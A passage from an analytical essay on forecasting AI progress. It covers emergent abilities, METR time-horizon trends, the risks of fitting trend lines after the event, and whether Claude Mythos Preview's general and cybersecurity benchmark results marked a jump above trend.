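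Michaud and colleagues tentatively found that skills in real language models have roughly the frequencies the theory requires. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for the steps directly by grouping examples whose loss changed in similar ways during training. They found breakthroughs in arithmetic and English that did not show in the average loss.

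Researchers can separate the two accounts by testing a task with only one step. With n equal to 1 there is nothing to multiply, so on the threshold account the probability of the right answer should rise gradually. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, using small language models that had to supply a single token, for instance to continue a repeated sequence. The probability of the right token stayed very low for much of training, then jumped between two consecutive saved versions, usually less than 1% of the training run apart.

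They also found that the jump probably happened because the model had just learned which earlier words to draw on. When they copied its attention patterns into the version from just before the jump, that version gained most of the improvement. Ten models of the same size, differing only in their random starting values, made the jump at different times. Larger models made it earlier on average, and some of the smallest never did.

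Training the same model many times also tests whether ability rises smoothly, because if it does, repeated runs should produce similar scores. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models to add long numbers, then tested them on numbers longer than any in their training data. The models split into those that had learned the method and those that had not. The split remained under a continuous measure of error, so exact-match scoring had not created it. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, but a developer who trained one model at each size would often have seen a leap.

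They saw a similar split in a language model with half a billion parameters, after resetting its last layers to random values and retraining it 80 times. But the two groups differed mainly in whether they had learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer, which is a minor ability. A model three times as large learned it every time.

These experiments show that single abilities can appear abruptly for reasons other than scoring. But the experiments used models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size, and tested mostly simple skills. Training a leading model 80 times would be too expensive, so nobody knows whether harder skills arrive this way in the largest systems. The threshold account fits the GPT-3 arithmetic better, since finer scoring and longer tests uncovered gradual improvement. Each account is probably true of some abilities. The two can also combine,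 because a job that needs 20 separate skills may be impossible with 19 of them, like Yudkowsky's system with 19 of its 20 ideas.

If p rises smoothly, a forecaster can use a finer score to see the gain coming, but if p itself jumps, she needs to find something inside the model that changes earlier. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes models that gradually learn useful internal features while their scores stay poor, then suddenly master the task.

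Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, used such a precursor to forecast when models would develop induction, the ability to copy a pattern from earlier in the text. The precursor was a component that takes information from the previous token. In 30 small models with identical settings, induction appeared after between 5,650 and 7,400 training steps. The precursor gave a median warning of 975 steps, while the best possible rule based on training loss gave only 50 steps, when the jump was practically under way. Howe then tested the forecasting rule, which was set in advance, on 20 new models with different settings or a different artificial language. Induction appeared within the predicted range in 19 of them.

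An abrupt ability can therefore be predictable, but this method requires knowing the mechanism. Howe also built a language in which the precursor was useful for another reason, and there it gave a false alarm in all ten models that could not learn induction. Combining it with a second signal removed the false alarms. The warning is also short, because the precursor typically appeared 84% of the way to the new ability. If induction took 100 days of training to appear, the developer would get about 16 days' notice, and outsiders might get none. No one has identified a comparable precursor for the ability to run AI research.

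### When a steady score is reassuring

Bengio and colleagues conclude that particular abilities can emerge unpredictably even while overall performance improves steadily. They report that researchers disagree about how unpredictable these leaps are, and that it is too early to know whether new methods will make them easier to forecast. Later work has narrowed this disagreement mostly for short tests with known answers, while researchers still disagree about as much as before over long real-world tasks.

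A steady score is reassuring about a particular use when the test measures that use directly, at the full length and reliability users need, and is big enough to detect rare successes. A success rate that has risen from 1% to 2% on complete deed disputes is much better evidence about the surveyors' near future than any average over 50 benchmarks. An average is least reassuring when it is close to its ceiling, because the last few points may include most of the practical gains, or when the feared use depends on a rare skill that hardly affects the average.

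The forecaster needs only a lower bound on the threshold to rule out a use for a while. If the deeds can't be worth automating below 99% success on each step, and the best system is at 95%, then under the model she has about 20 months before she has to worry, provided the trend continues. To defend such a bound, she would need to know how many steps must succeed in a row, how much harm a mistake does, how easily someone can check the work, and how many attempts the system gets. People in the trade can answer most of these questions before any AI can do the job. Thresholds for misuse are harder to bound, because an attacker who can try a thousand times may be satisfied with a success rate of 1%.

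She also needs to know how widely the thresholds are spread. Suppose the valuable jobs range from 10 to 10,000 steps, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and each becomes practical at 50% success. In the model, they become practical over seven years, so total usefulness grows steadily even though the change surprises people in each trade. If the jobs are all within a factor of two in length, they become practical within about eight months. A single surprising use fits both cases, so it does little to raise the probability of a large sudden gain. Several valuable, unrelated uses arriving together, with no unusual movement in the scores, would be stronger evidence, because closely bunched thresholds would produce that pattern.

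The threshold for automating AI research differs from the others because a system that crossed it could make scores rise faster. Even if the other thresholds were well spread out, that would then give little reassurance, and a defensible lower bound on this threshold would help forecasters more than one on any other.

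## Whether a trend may be fitted after the event

To use a threshold as a warning, a forecaster needs a trend that reliably shows when AI systems will reach it. But people often draw the trend only after a surprising result. Barnett plotted his Penn Treebank scores more than a year after GPT-3 came out, and found the model close to the trend line. Yudkowsky complained that somebody can always find such a line in hindsight. If he is right, nobody should be reassured to hear that a result was "on trend".

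*Retrospective trend fitting* means drawing a trend through past results after learning the result that the trend should explain. It can involve running old systems on a test created after their release (*back-measurement*), choosing which measure to plot, or choosing the shape of the curve and where one trend gives way to another. Back-measurement produces new data, which may contradict the researcher's theory. Choosing a measure or a curve is riskier, because the researcher can see beforehand which choice will support the theory.

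### Running old systems on new tests

Forecasters need to measure older AI systems retrospectively because each benchmark is useful for only a short time. GPT-2 would score zero on FrontierMath, and *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that nobody has yet built tests hard enough for the AI systems of several years from now. METR puts old and new systems on one graph by comparing how long the tasks they can do would take a person.

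Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks. Of these, 66 were single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 were software tasks of between one minute and 30 hours, and seven were machine learning research problems of eight hours each. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the average time of their successful attempts (the geometric mean) became the length of the task. Each AI system then tried each task about eight times. For each system, the researchers fitted the curve

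p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of a task, p is the system's chance of completing it, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The remaining number, h, is the time horizon. When t equals h, p is 50%. If a system has a horizon of 60 minutes and β is 0.86, for example, it should complete 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour ones.

The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, released in February 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. Over that period, the horizon of the leading systems doubled about every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

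METR collected most of this evidence years after the early systems came out, but that alone is no reason to distrust it. Nobody could change GPT-2 in 2025 to make it fit the trend. The curve that gives each system its horizon also doesn't use the system's release date, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. The horizons could therefore have been scattered across the graph, but they followed a trend.

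However, the researchers chose the tasks and testing conditions when they already knew roughly what each system could do. This could bias the trend in several ways.

One problem is that the 2025 trend used just 12 leading systems, and only seven of them came from 2024 and 2025, when progress seemed to speed up. METR warns on its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may skip some releases entirely because its capacity is limited.

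The tasks may also suit current systems. The blog post *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range where the horizons of the best 2025 systems fell. Many tasks of about that length were cybersecurity contests or machine learning problems, which AI companies had their own reasons to train on. The post doesn't accuse anyone of cheating, but if companies train on the kinds of work that METR tests, new systems will improve faster on METR's tasks than at work in general, and the trend will be too steep.

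A METR researcher replied in the comments that the trend is still exponential when other curves replace the one above. That reply addresses a separate complaint about the curve, but not the choice of topics. METR also made the very short tasks to get measurable results from systems from before 2023. As a check, Kwa and colleagues left those tasks out and found that the trend from 2023 to 2025 broadly agreed with the longer one, though it was about 20% faster.

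Old systems may also get worse *elicitation*, meaning the prompting, tools, computing budget and effort that testers use to draw out what a system can do. OpenAI no longer offers the original GPT-3, so METR tested a later model that the company advertises as equivalent. Testing software matters too. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compared its old software with a new package on the same tasks. With the new package, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, while that of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model, rose from 122 minutes to 164. The confidence intervals overlap, but GPT-4o's task scores were significantly better with the old software. Testers who write prompts and tools for current systems probably help old systems less than people did when those systems were new, which would also make the trend too steep.

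The human times are also uncertain. For 29% of the 228 tasks in the later version of the test, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's value instead. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. A systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Errors that raise or lower all the horizons together don't change the slope. Stronger professionals may have attempted the harder tasks, which might change the slope, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias.

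### Long trends and short ones

These biases matter much less over six years than over two. The time horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, which is 11.7 doublings in about 2,250 days, or one every 193 days. If GPT-2's true horizon was eight seconds and poor elicitation hid three-quarters of it, the doubling time would be 233 days. A fourfold error in the starting point therefore lengthens the doubling time by only about a fifth, and progress still looks very fast.

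*Time Horizon 1.1* shows how much less stable a short trend is. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others. It then re-ran 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, none of them from before 2023. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimated time horizon fell by 35% for one version of GPT-4 and 57% for another, and rose by 55% for GPT-5.

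The effect is easiest to see by comparing two models. On the old tasks, the first version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes, which means the horizon doubled every 188 days between their release dates. On the new tasks, the same models had horizons of 3.5 and 214 minutes, which means it doubled every 148 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, which is natural when tasks are added without rigid selection rules.

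In November 2026 METR changed the test again. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR also tested AI systems on work that calls for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the systems had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none useful.

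The estimated doubling time has fallen from about seven months to 3.6 in under two years. Some of that drop is real acceleration, because the new figure describes newer systems, but some may come from changes to the tasks. METR's work is good evidence that horizons have grown exponentially for years, but weaker evidence that the pace changed in a particular quarter.

### Choosing the measure once the result is known

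The olympiad gold medals of July 2025 surprised many people, even though Yudkowsky and Christiano had put odds on such a result more than three years earlier. Afterwards, a commenter in an online debate about AI timelines argued that the medals were exactly on trend.

Contestants get an average of 90 minutes for each problem, and gold required about five of the six problems, or 83%. The commenter reasoned that a system that completes 80% of 90-minute tasks should win gold at least half the time. OpenAI's staff had said that a public model this capable could be expected around the end of the year, so the commenter counted the result as belonging to December 2025. If METR's 80% horizon (the length of task that a system completes 80% of the time) doubled every 3.45 months, it would reach 98 minutes that month, just over the 90 needed for gold.

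The arithmetic is fine, but the commenter made at least four choices after seeing the result, including the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so o3's 80% horizon was probably about 22 minutes in April 2025. On the seven-month trend, it would have reached only about 50 minutes by December. The same paper also applied METR's method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, and got a doubling time of around 70 days, which would give about 250 minutes by December. Some doubling time between these two was bound to fit the result.

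The commenter also chose the date. In July, when the contest took place, the commenter's trend was at about 36 minutes, so the result came four or five months ahead of it. The commenter also chose the 80% success rate and assumed that 90 minutes of olympiad mathematics is equivalent to 90 minutes of software work.

An earlier result counts against that last assumption. In 2024 DeepMind's specialised systems won two-thirds of the available points. By the commenter's reasoning, AI could then complete about two-thirds of 90-minute tasks. But GPT-4o, released two months before, had a 50% horizon of about five minutes on METR's software tasks. The comparison isn't fair, because DeepMind's systems had extra time and human help, but it does show that the conversion from software to mathematics depends heavily on which system the forecaster has in mind.

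For this to count as a prediction, someone would have had to publish the doubling time, the starting point, the conversion and a rule for dating unreleased models before July 2025. They would also have had to give a probability for gold and say what result would count as a miss. The commenter's version could still have been useful as a forecast of the next result, since it implied that a public model would have an 80% horizon of more than 90 minutes by the end of 2025. The best public model METR had measured by then, Claude Opus 4.5, had a 50% horizon of 320 minutes. If that was still four to six times the 80% horizon, the model's 80% horizon was between 53 and 80 minutes, slightly below the forecast.

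The choice of unit can matter as much as the choice of test. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* observed that o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 completed 66%, 70% and 75% of METR's tasks. Progress in 2025 looks modest when plotted as these percentages, but when plotted as time horizons, Claude Opus 4.5 is about three times as good as o3. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that, unlike the Celsius scale, no measure of AI capability has units of constant size. A higher score usually means a better system, but it can't show how much better. On this view, whether AI appears to be improving exponentially depends partly on the unit chosen.

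Nguyen and Fithian found a case of this in METR's data. They used the results of 26 AI systems to estimate how hard each task was for AI, and compared that with how long the task took people. Difficulty rose steadily with task length, except between two and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

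The flat stretch might explain some of the apparent acceleration in 2024. From GPT-4o in May 2024 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the horizon rose from about five minutes to about an hour, doubling roughly every 80 days, and most of those doublings were below 30 minutes. But by GPT-5 in August 2025 the horizon had risen from an hour to 214 minutes, doubling every 89 days, and this rise was entirely above the flat stretch. The flat stretch can't be the whole explanation, because the fast pace continued where tasks really were getting harder.

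The largest gap is between benchmarks and real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared 80% horizons projected from benchmark scores with those that OpenAI and Google reported for internal work. The projections were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's graph implied. The internal figures matter more for forecasting when AI will automate research, but they cover only a few months so far.

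### Combining many measures into one

A forecaster can reduce her freedom to pick a convenient measure by using all of them. The research group Epoch AI does something close to this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which puts AI systems on a single scale of latent ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It assumes that

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

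where C is the system's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores at once.

This lets researchers compare systems that never took the same test. Suppose α is 1 for two benchmarks, and an old system scores 88% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one. Its ability is then two units above the easy test's difficulty and two units below the hard test's. If a new system hasn't taken the easy test but scores 50% on the hard one, its ability equals the hard test's difficulty, which puts it two units ahead of the old system. Ho and colleagues applied this method to 179 systems and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores, which cover less than a fifth of the possible system-benchmark pairs.

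The equation doesn't include the date or the amount of computing power, so it doesn't force ability to rise steadily. Even so, the leading systems improved in a roughly straight line, by about 0.55 units a year. Ability on this scale also matched the logarithm of METR's time horizon well, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect match), compared with 0.62 for the typical single benchmark. This is a good sign that the two methods are measuring something real, though Epoch's benchmarks and METR's tasks both include a lot of programming.

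The ECI still depends on somebody's choice of benchmarks, and adding a new one can shift the estimated abilities of old systems, because all the results are fitted together. The zero point and the size of a unit are also arbitrary, so Lewis's objection still applies. The index also treats ability as a single quantity. Claude models did better than it predicted on software repairs and worse on a test that uses images. Like any average, the index can hide a large leap in one skill.

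### Choosing the curve or the break

After settling on a measure, a researcher can still choose among many curves to fit. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI tried to make that choice with less hindsight, using four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

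For each measure it tried eight candidate curves. One was a straight line, one was a line with at most one break, and five were curves that bend upwards, the steepest of which reaches infinity at a finite date. The eighth used separate lines for ordinary models and for *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. The first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview, came out in September 2024.

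A more flexible curve will nearly always pass closer to the points used to fit it, so Epoch AI scored the curves on points not used to fit them. For the time horizon, it fitted each curve to the results up to January 2024 and measured the curve's error on later results. It then added one more result, fitted the curves again, and repeated this to the end of the data. The main score was the error over the following six months, a period Epoch AI had chosen in advance.

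There was strong evidence that progress had accelerated on three of the four measures, all except WeirdML. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models fitted those three best overall, with reasoning models starting higher and improving about two to three times as fast. Several of the upward-bending curves fitted nearly as well, so we can't tell from the data how fast progress is now. A single straight line fitted WeirdML, but it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too few to reveal a break reliably.

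This is much better evidence than a line drawn by eye, but the researchers still had the benefit of hindsight. They left the later results out when fitting the curves, but they knew those results when they chose the eight candidates. By 2026 everybody knew that reasoning models had been important, which is presumably why one candidate gave them their own line. Nobody could have fitted that line before September 2024, because there were no reasoning models yet. The study is therefore evidence that the trend broke, but it is little help in judging whether a forecaster could have seen the break coming. The three measures are also not independent, because all of them lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and companies have trained their models hardest.

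The result makes it harder to argue that AI has simply stayed on its trend line. The best description of three leading measures includes a step and a change of slope, a pattern AI Impacts often found in its historical cases.

Two months earlier, in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) had fitted a very different curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading systems. They used a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve whose growth speeds up until an inflection point, then slows until the curve levels off. The fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, so growth should already have been slowing. Its average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve.

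That comparison is less impressive than it looks, as Ge and colleagues partly acknowledge. They fitted the sigmoid to minimise errors in minutes, while METR fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons. An error of 20 minutes on a recent system is large when measured in minutes but very small on a logarithmic scale. Ge and colleagues also had so few data points that they scored the curve on the same ones they had used to fit it.

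The sigmoid failed as a forecast almost at once, because later results exceeded its ceiling. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. The best horizons in mid-2025 were around 100 minutes, and the curve passes within a few minutes of most of the points, so its ceiling must be a little over 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 systems, had a horizon of 289 minutes on the same tasks, though with a very wide margin of error. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours on the revised tasks, and even the bottom of its confidence interval was far above the ceiling.

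Ge and colleagues had said they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to offer a forecast of their own. Their more general argument still holds. They proved that if overall capability is the product of several technologies, each following its own S-curve, it can keep growing quickly until the last of them levels off. Years of exponential growth therefore don't show that the next technology will arrive in time. Their version with separate curves for base models and reasoning put the inflection point for reasoning in June 2026, but METR still found rapid doubling that November.

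Breaks in a trend can also be fitted after the event. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws one METR graph of Anthropic's models with several sets of trend lines, and a jump followed by a steeper slope also fits the data quite well.

### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers of science would say that Ge and colleagues *accommodated* METR's data. Researchers accommodate a result when they build a theory to fit it, and *predict* a result when they have the theory first. Many people feel that prediction is better evidence, but it isn't obvious why the order should matter, since the theory and the data are the same in both cases.

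Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober's argument in "Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting" (2004) applies well to trend lines. Someone who already has the data can keep adjusting a curve until it fits even the noise. Such a curve is *overfitted* and will predict badly. A successful prediction is only indirect evidence that the curve's author avoided this. If other people can see how she built the curve and how many numbers she was free to adjust, they can judge the risk directly, and when she drew it matters much less.

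Roger White's "The Epistemic Advantage of Prediction over Accommodation" (2003) looks at the theorist's method instead. If she was going to make her theory fit whatever happened, the fit can't show that her method tends to produce true theories. A successful prediction can show this, because an unreliable method would probably have predicted wrongly. On both accounts, the more freedom someone had to adjust a theory to known data, the weaker the evidence from its fit.

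A trend fitted after the event can be much weaker evidence than a forecast made before it, and Bayes factors can measure the difference. Suppose a forecaster publishes a range for next year's best score. She thinks the result has an 80% chance of falling inside it if progress is steady and a 20% chance if a sudden gain is coming. A result inside the range then favours steady progress by 4 to 1. If she instead waits for the result and looks for a trend that passes close to it, she has many measures and curves to try. She might find such a trend 95% of the time if progress is steady and 90% if it isn't, so finding one favours steady progress by only about 1.06 to 1.

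A few choices about how to fit a trend can make it likely that at least one trend will match the result by luck. Six measures, three starting dates, two success rates and two kinds of curve give 72 possible trends. If each had a 5% chance of passing close to the result by luck, and they were independent, at least one would do so about 97% of the time. Real trends overlap a great deal, but even if the 72 are equivalent to only ten independent ones, the chance is 40%.

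A trend that somebody fitted afterwards can count as evidence, then, if other people can see that the fitter had little room to adjust it. In practice they should check that:

- the measure was already in use, or the reason for choosing it doesn't depend on the result;
- the fitter reports the other measures, starting dates and success rates that she could have used, and the conclusion survives most of them;
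- old systems had suitable prompts and tools, and nobody picked the tasks according to which systems could do them;
- the curve predicts results it was not fitted to, and does so better than a straight line;
- the trend gives a range for some result that nobody has measured yet.

Barnett's graph does fairly well on the first of these tests, because researchers had used the Penn Treebank for years before GPT-3. The olympiad argument fails nearly all of them. METR's seven-month trend does well except on the choice of tasks, and it has since been put to the last test.

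Besides that long trend, Kwa and colleagues reported a doubling time of 143 days for the models of 2024, but they had little confidence in this faster trend because it rested on only seven systems. Starting from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, the long trend implies a horizon of about 13 hours by late November 2026, and the faster one implies about 31 hours. METR's figure of up to 27 hours is much closer to the faster trend. That trend was a doubtful fit in 2025 but became a fairly successful prediction, and people who dismissed it because of the small sample would have expected too short a horizon.

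The change of tasks makes even this comparison less exact. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) replaced the January forecast of 24 hours by the end of the year with a guess of more than 100 hours. METR's November figure is close to 24 hours, but it comes from the new, harder tasks, and the old ones had become too easy to separate the best systems. Nobody can say for certain which forecast was better without knowing how the two sets of tasks compare. Forecasts should name the version of the test, and METR could make them easier to score by running several of the same systems on both versions whenever it changes the tasks.

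## Whether a new application shows a new capability

A model can seem to have gained a new ability when people have only spent more on using it, much as AI can seem to improve faster than it did when the tests change. Suppose the surveyors found that AI could reconcile old property deeds just after a foundation gave them $1 million for computing and two engineers to set everything up. The newest model may have an ability that earlier ones lacked, but last year's model might also have done the job if anyone had spent as much on it, given it the same tools, or thought to try it.

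If no earlier model could do the job at any reasonable price, ability rose between one model and the next, and a forecaster can ask how far above trend it rose. If the new use became possible through more spending, better elicitation or more attention, the ability was there earlier and may have grown gradually, so she can learn little from the date of the new use about how fast models are improving. She should still take the new use into account, because unused abilities in existing models can come into use as quickly as somebody pays for them, and that could also be sudden.

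Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is a case where both kinds of evidence appeared at once. The model scored above trend on general and security tests, and within weeks software makers were recording far more *vulnerabilities* (weaknesses that an attacker could use) than they had the year before. Because of the model's security skills, Anthropic kept it from general release and gave access to selected companies and open-source projects through Project Glasswing. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, the main dispute is whether the model was much better at security work than existing models.

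### General performance

Anthropic tracks its models on its own version of the ECI, Epoch AI's single scale of ability. This version uses hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal ones, so its scores differ from Epoch AI's. Anthropic's leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, followed a trend of 13.6 points of improvement a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, was only about one point above it, or less than a month ahead.

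Anthropic also estimated that its progress had sped up to between 1.9 and 4.3 times the earlier pace, depending on when it assumed the faster pace began. The high figure comes from a start at Opus 4.6, two months before Mythos Preview, and the low one from a start at Opus 4.5, about four and a half months before. Most of the difference comes from spreading the same gain over a longer period. An extra 5.8 points over two months adds about 35 points a year to the old rate of 13.6, which makes progress 3.6 times as fast. Over four and a half months, it adds only about 15 points a year, which makes progress 2.1 times as fast. A single model above the trend line isn't enough to establish which figure is right, or whether the pace changed at all.

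Scores from later models are better evidence. In June, Anthropic reported 158.9 for Mythos Preview and 161.3 for its successor, Mythos 5, a gain of 2.4 points in nine weeks. That is almost exactly the gain expected at the old rate. Progress at 4.3 times the old rate would have added about ten points, which is well outside the margin of error, but progress at 1.9 times the old rate would have added 4.5, which was still possible. In September, Anthropic scored Mythos 5.1 another 2.5 points higher. The total gain was 4.9 points in about five months, compared with an expected 5.7 at the old rate and nearly 11 at 1.9 times that rate. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had raised the trend line once without permanently speeding up progress, which seems right for the models it had tested by then.

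The cause of the shift is less clear. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributes the gains it can identify to human research, with little help from the AI models of the time. It showed outside reviewers more detail but hasn't published it. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought the shift was more likely to come from a fluke, a catch-up with competitors or an unusually large training run than from AI speeding up its own development. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's previous best model, which suggests it was about five times as large. Opus 4.7 scored almost exactly on the old trend line, and the blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, took this as further evidence that Mythos Preview's extra score came from its size.

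Size probably isn't the whole explanation. In July, Claude Opus 5 became the first Opus-class model to score above the old line, and Anthropic could not distinguish its score from Mythos 5's. If Opus 5 is smaller, as its class suggests, Anthropic needed only a few months to get similar results without the extra size.

Even if size explains most of the gain, the money behind it went to training, unlike the surveyors' grant. When a developer pays for training, the new model gains an ability that the earlier one didn't have, whereas a user who pays to run a model may only bring out an ability it already had.

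### A jump for Anthropic or a jump for AI

Anthropic's trend line contains only Anthropic's models. Naam converted the scores to Epoch AI's scale and added other companies' models. According to thezvi's *Claude Mythos #3*, the converted scores showed Claude moving from well below OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead of them, with no acceleration in AI as a whole.

*How good is Mythos?*, an analysis from about a month after the announcement, reached a similar conclusion from public benchmark scores. Using the tests in Epoch AI's index, it put Mythos Preview about one month ahead of the trend for all companies, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. Replacing a flawed coding test with a better one and adding a few others raised the estimate to two months. Both figures may be slightly too high, because the analysis dates other models from their general release and Mythos Preview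 from its announcement.

Todd suspected that the two indices differed because Anthropic's included more coding and more autonomous tasks. A reader replied that Naam's graph used Anthropic's scores, converted to the other index's scale. So Naam and Anthropic disagreed less about how capable the model was than about which earlier models to compare it with.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, questioned whether Naam's comparison meant much. thezvi thought it did but still preferred to compare Claude models with each other. Earlier Claude models had particular weaknesses that lowered their scores on this kind of index, and Mythos Preview probably shared them. If so, a Claude model that matches OpenAI's on the index may be more capable.

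That argument has some force, but the right comparison also depends on what the forecaster wants to know. To judge whether AI as a whole leapt forward, a forecaster should compare the new model with the best earlier model from any company, which makes one or two months the better estimate. The five-month figure is more useful to someone worried about how far a single developer can advance between releases. AI Impacts would not count either figure as even a moderate discontinuity.

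### The security benchmarks

The gap looks larger in security. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index, adapting the method behind the ECI. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from about the same time, was three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Mythos Preview probably made the larger jump, though the intervals overlap a little.

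*How good is Mythos?* had addressed almost the same question a month earlier and reached a very different answer. For each security benchmark with enough data, it fitted a trend to the best earlier scores and estimated how many months ahead of that trend Mythos Preview was. The median across benchmarks was 0.75 months, and the 90th percentile was only 2.6 months. GPT-5.5 was slightly further ahead, at 1.36 months.

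One reason for the difference is that some of the early results came from an unfinished version of Mythos Preview. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated computer networks, where they must complete a long series of steps without help. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on these tests, in a field that was already advancing quickly. The early version finished one network, a 32-step attack, in three of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 finished it in two. No model had finished the harder network at that point. The institute then tested the version that Anthropic's partners had been using since April. That version finished the first network in six of ten attempts and the harder one in three of ten, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

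Several benchmarks were also too easy to separate the best models. Scores on one of them, Cybench, had risen from 17% to 100% in eighteen months, and a perfect score doesn't show whether a model is slightly or far better than the test requires. *How good is Mythos?* treated another benchmark, CyberGym, as the best evidence against a large jump and as a test with plenty of room for higher scores. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on it, and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%.

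Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym scores were already close to the highest achievable, because some problems give too little detail and the instructions are unclear. Leading models could crash the software more than 95% of the time if any flaw counted, but the benchmark gives credit only for the intended one. In April, Anthropic considered CyberGym more informative than older tests, but by July it had dropped the benchmark because the best models scored at or near the maximum.

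Taking a median worsened the effect of these easy tests. Suppose a model is ahead by 0, 0, 1, 8 and 10 months on five benchmarks, and the zeros come from tests that can't measure further improvement. The median lead is one month, while the average is almost four. Epoch AI's index included two new, harder benchmarks, and Mythos Preview's large gains on them account for a good part of its lead.

Results from ExploitBench, one of the new tests, also show how much the scoring matters. The test gives a model known vulnerabilities and awards up to 16 points for progress towards a complete attack. Anthropic later reported average scores of 5.6 for Opus 4.8 and 10.8 for Mythos 5. But Opus 4.8 completed the attack only twice in all its attempts, while Mythos 5 completed it 132 times. So when partial progress roughly doubled, complete success went from almost never to often, much as in the surveyors'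 100-step job.

Epoch AI's estimate is better because it uses the right version of the model and tests that could still distinguish the best models. But some of the scores came from the developers themselves, and the new benchmarks were available only because people had started building harder tests at about the time they mattered most. Nearly all of the fifteen benchmarks also measure exploitation, which means turning a weakness into a working attack. They provide much less evidence about discovery, which means finding the weakness in the first place, and the jump in recorded vulnerabilities mainly reflected discovery.

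### More vulnerabilities and more money

Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations recorded. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. These figures will probably rise, since an organisation may publicly record a vulnerability some time after finding it.

This was not quite a new application as defined earlier, because Vaniver had named this use in 2021 and the security startup AISLE had been using AI to find vulnerabilities in open-source software since mid-2025. As with AlphaFold 2, the date and scale were more surprising than the use itself.

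Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that leading models had done a year's worth of one kind of security testing in under three weeks. Neither report is neutral evidence that Mythos Preview was special, because Anthropic's partners had received free access and Palo Alto Networks was also describing OpenAI's models.

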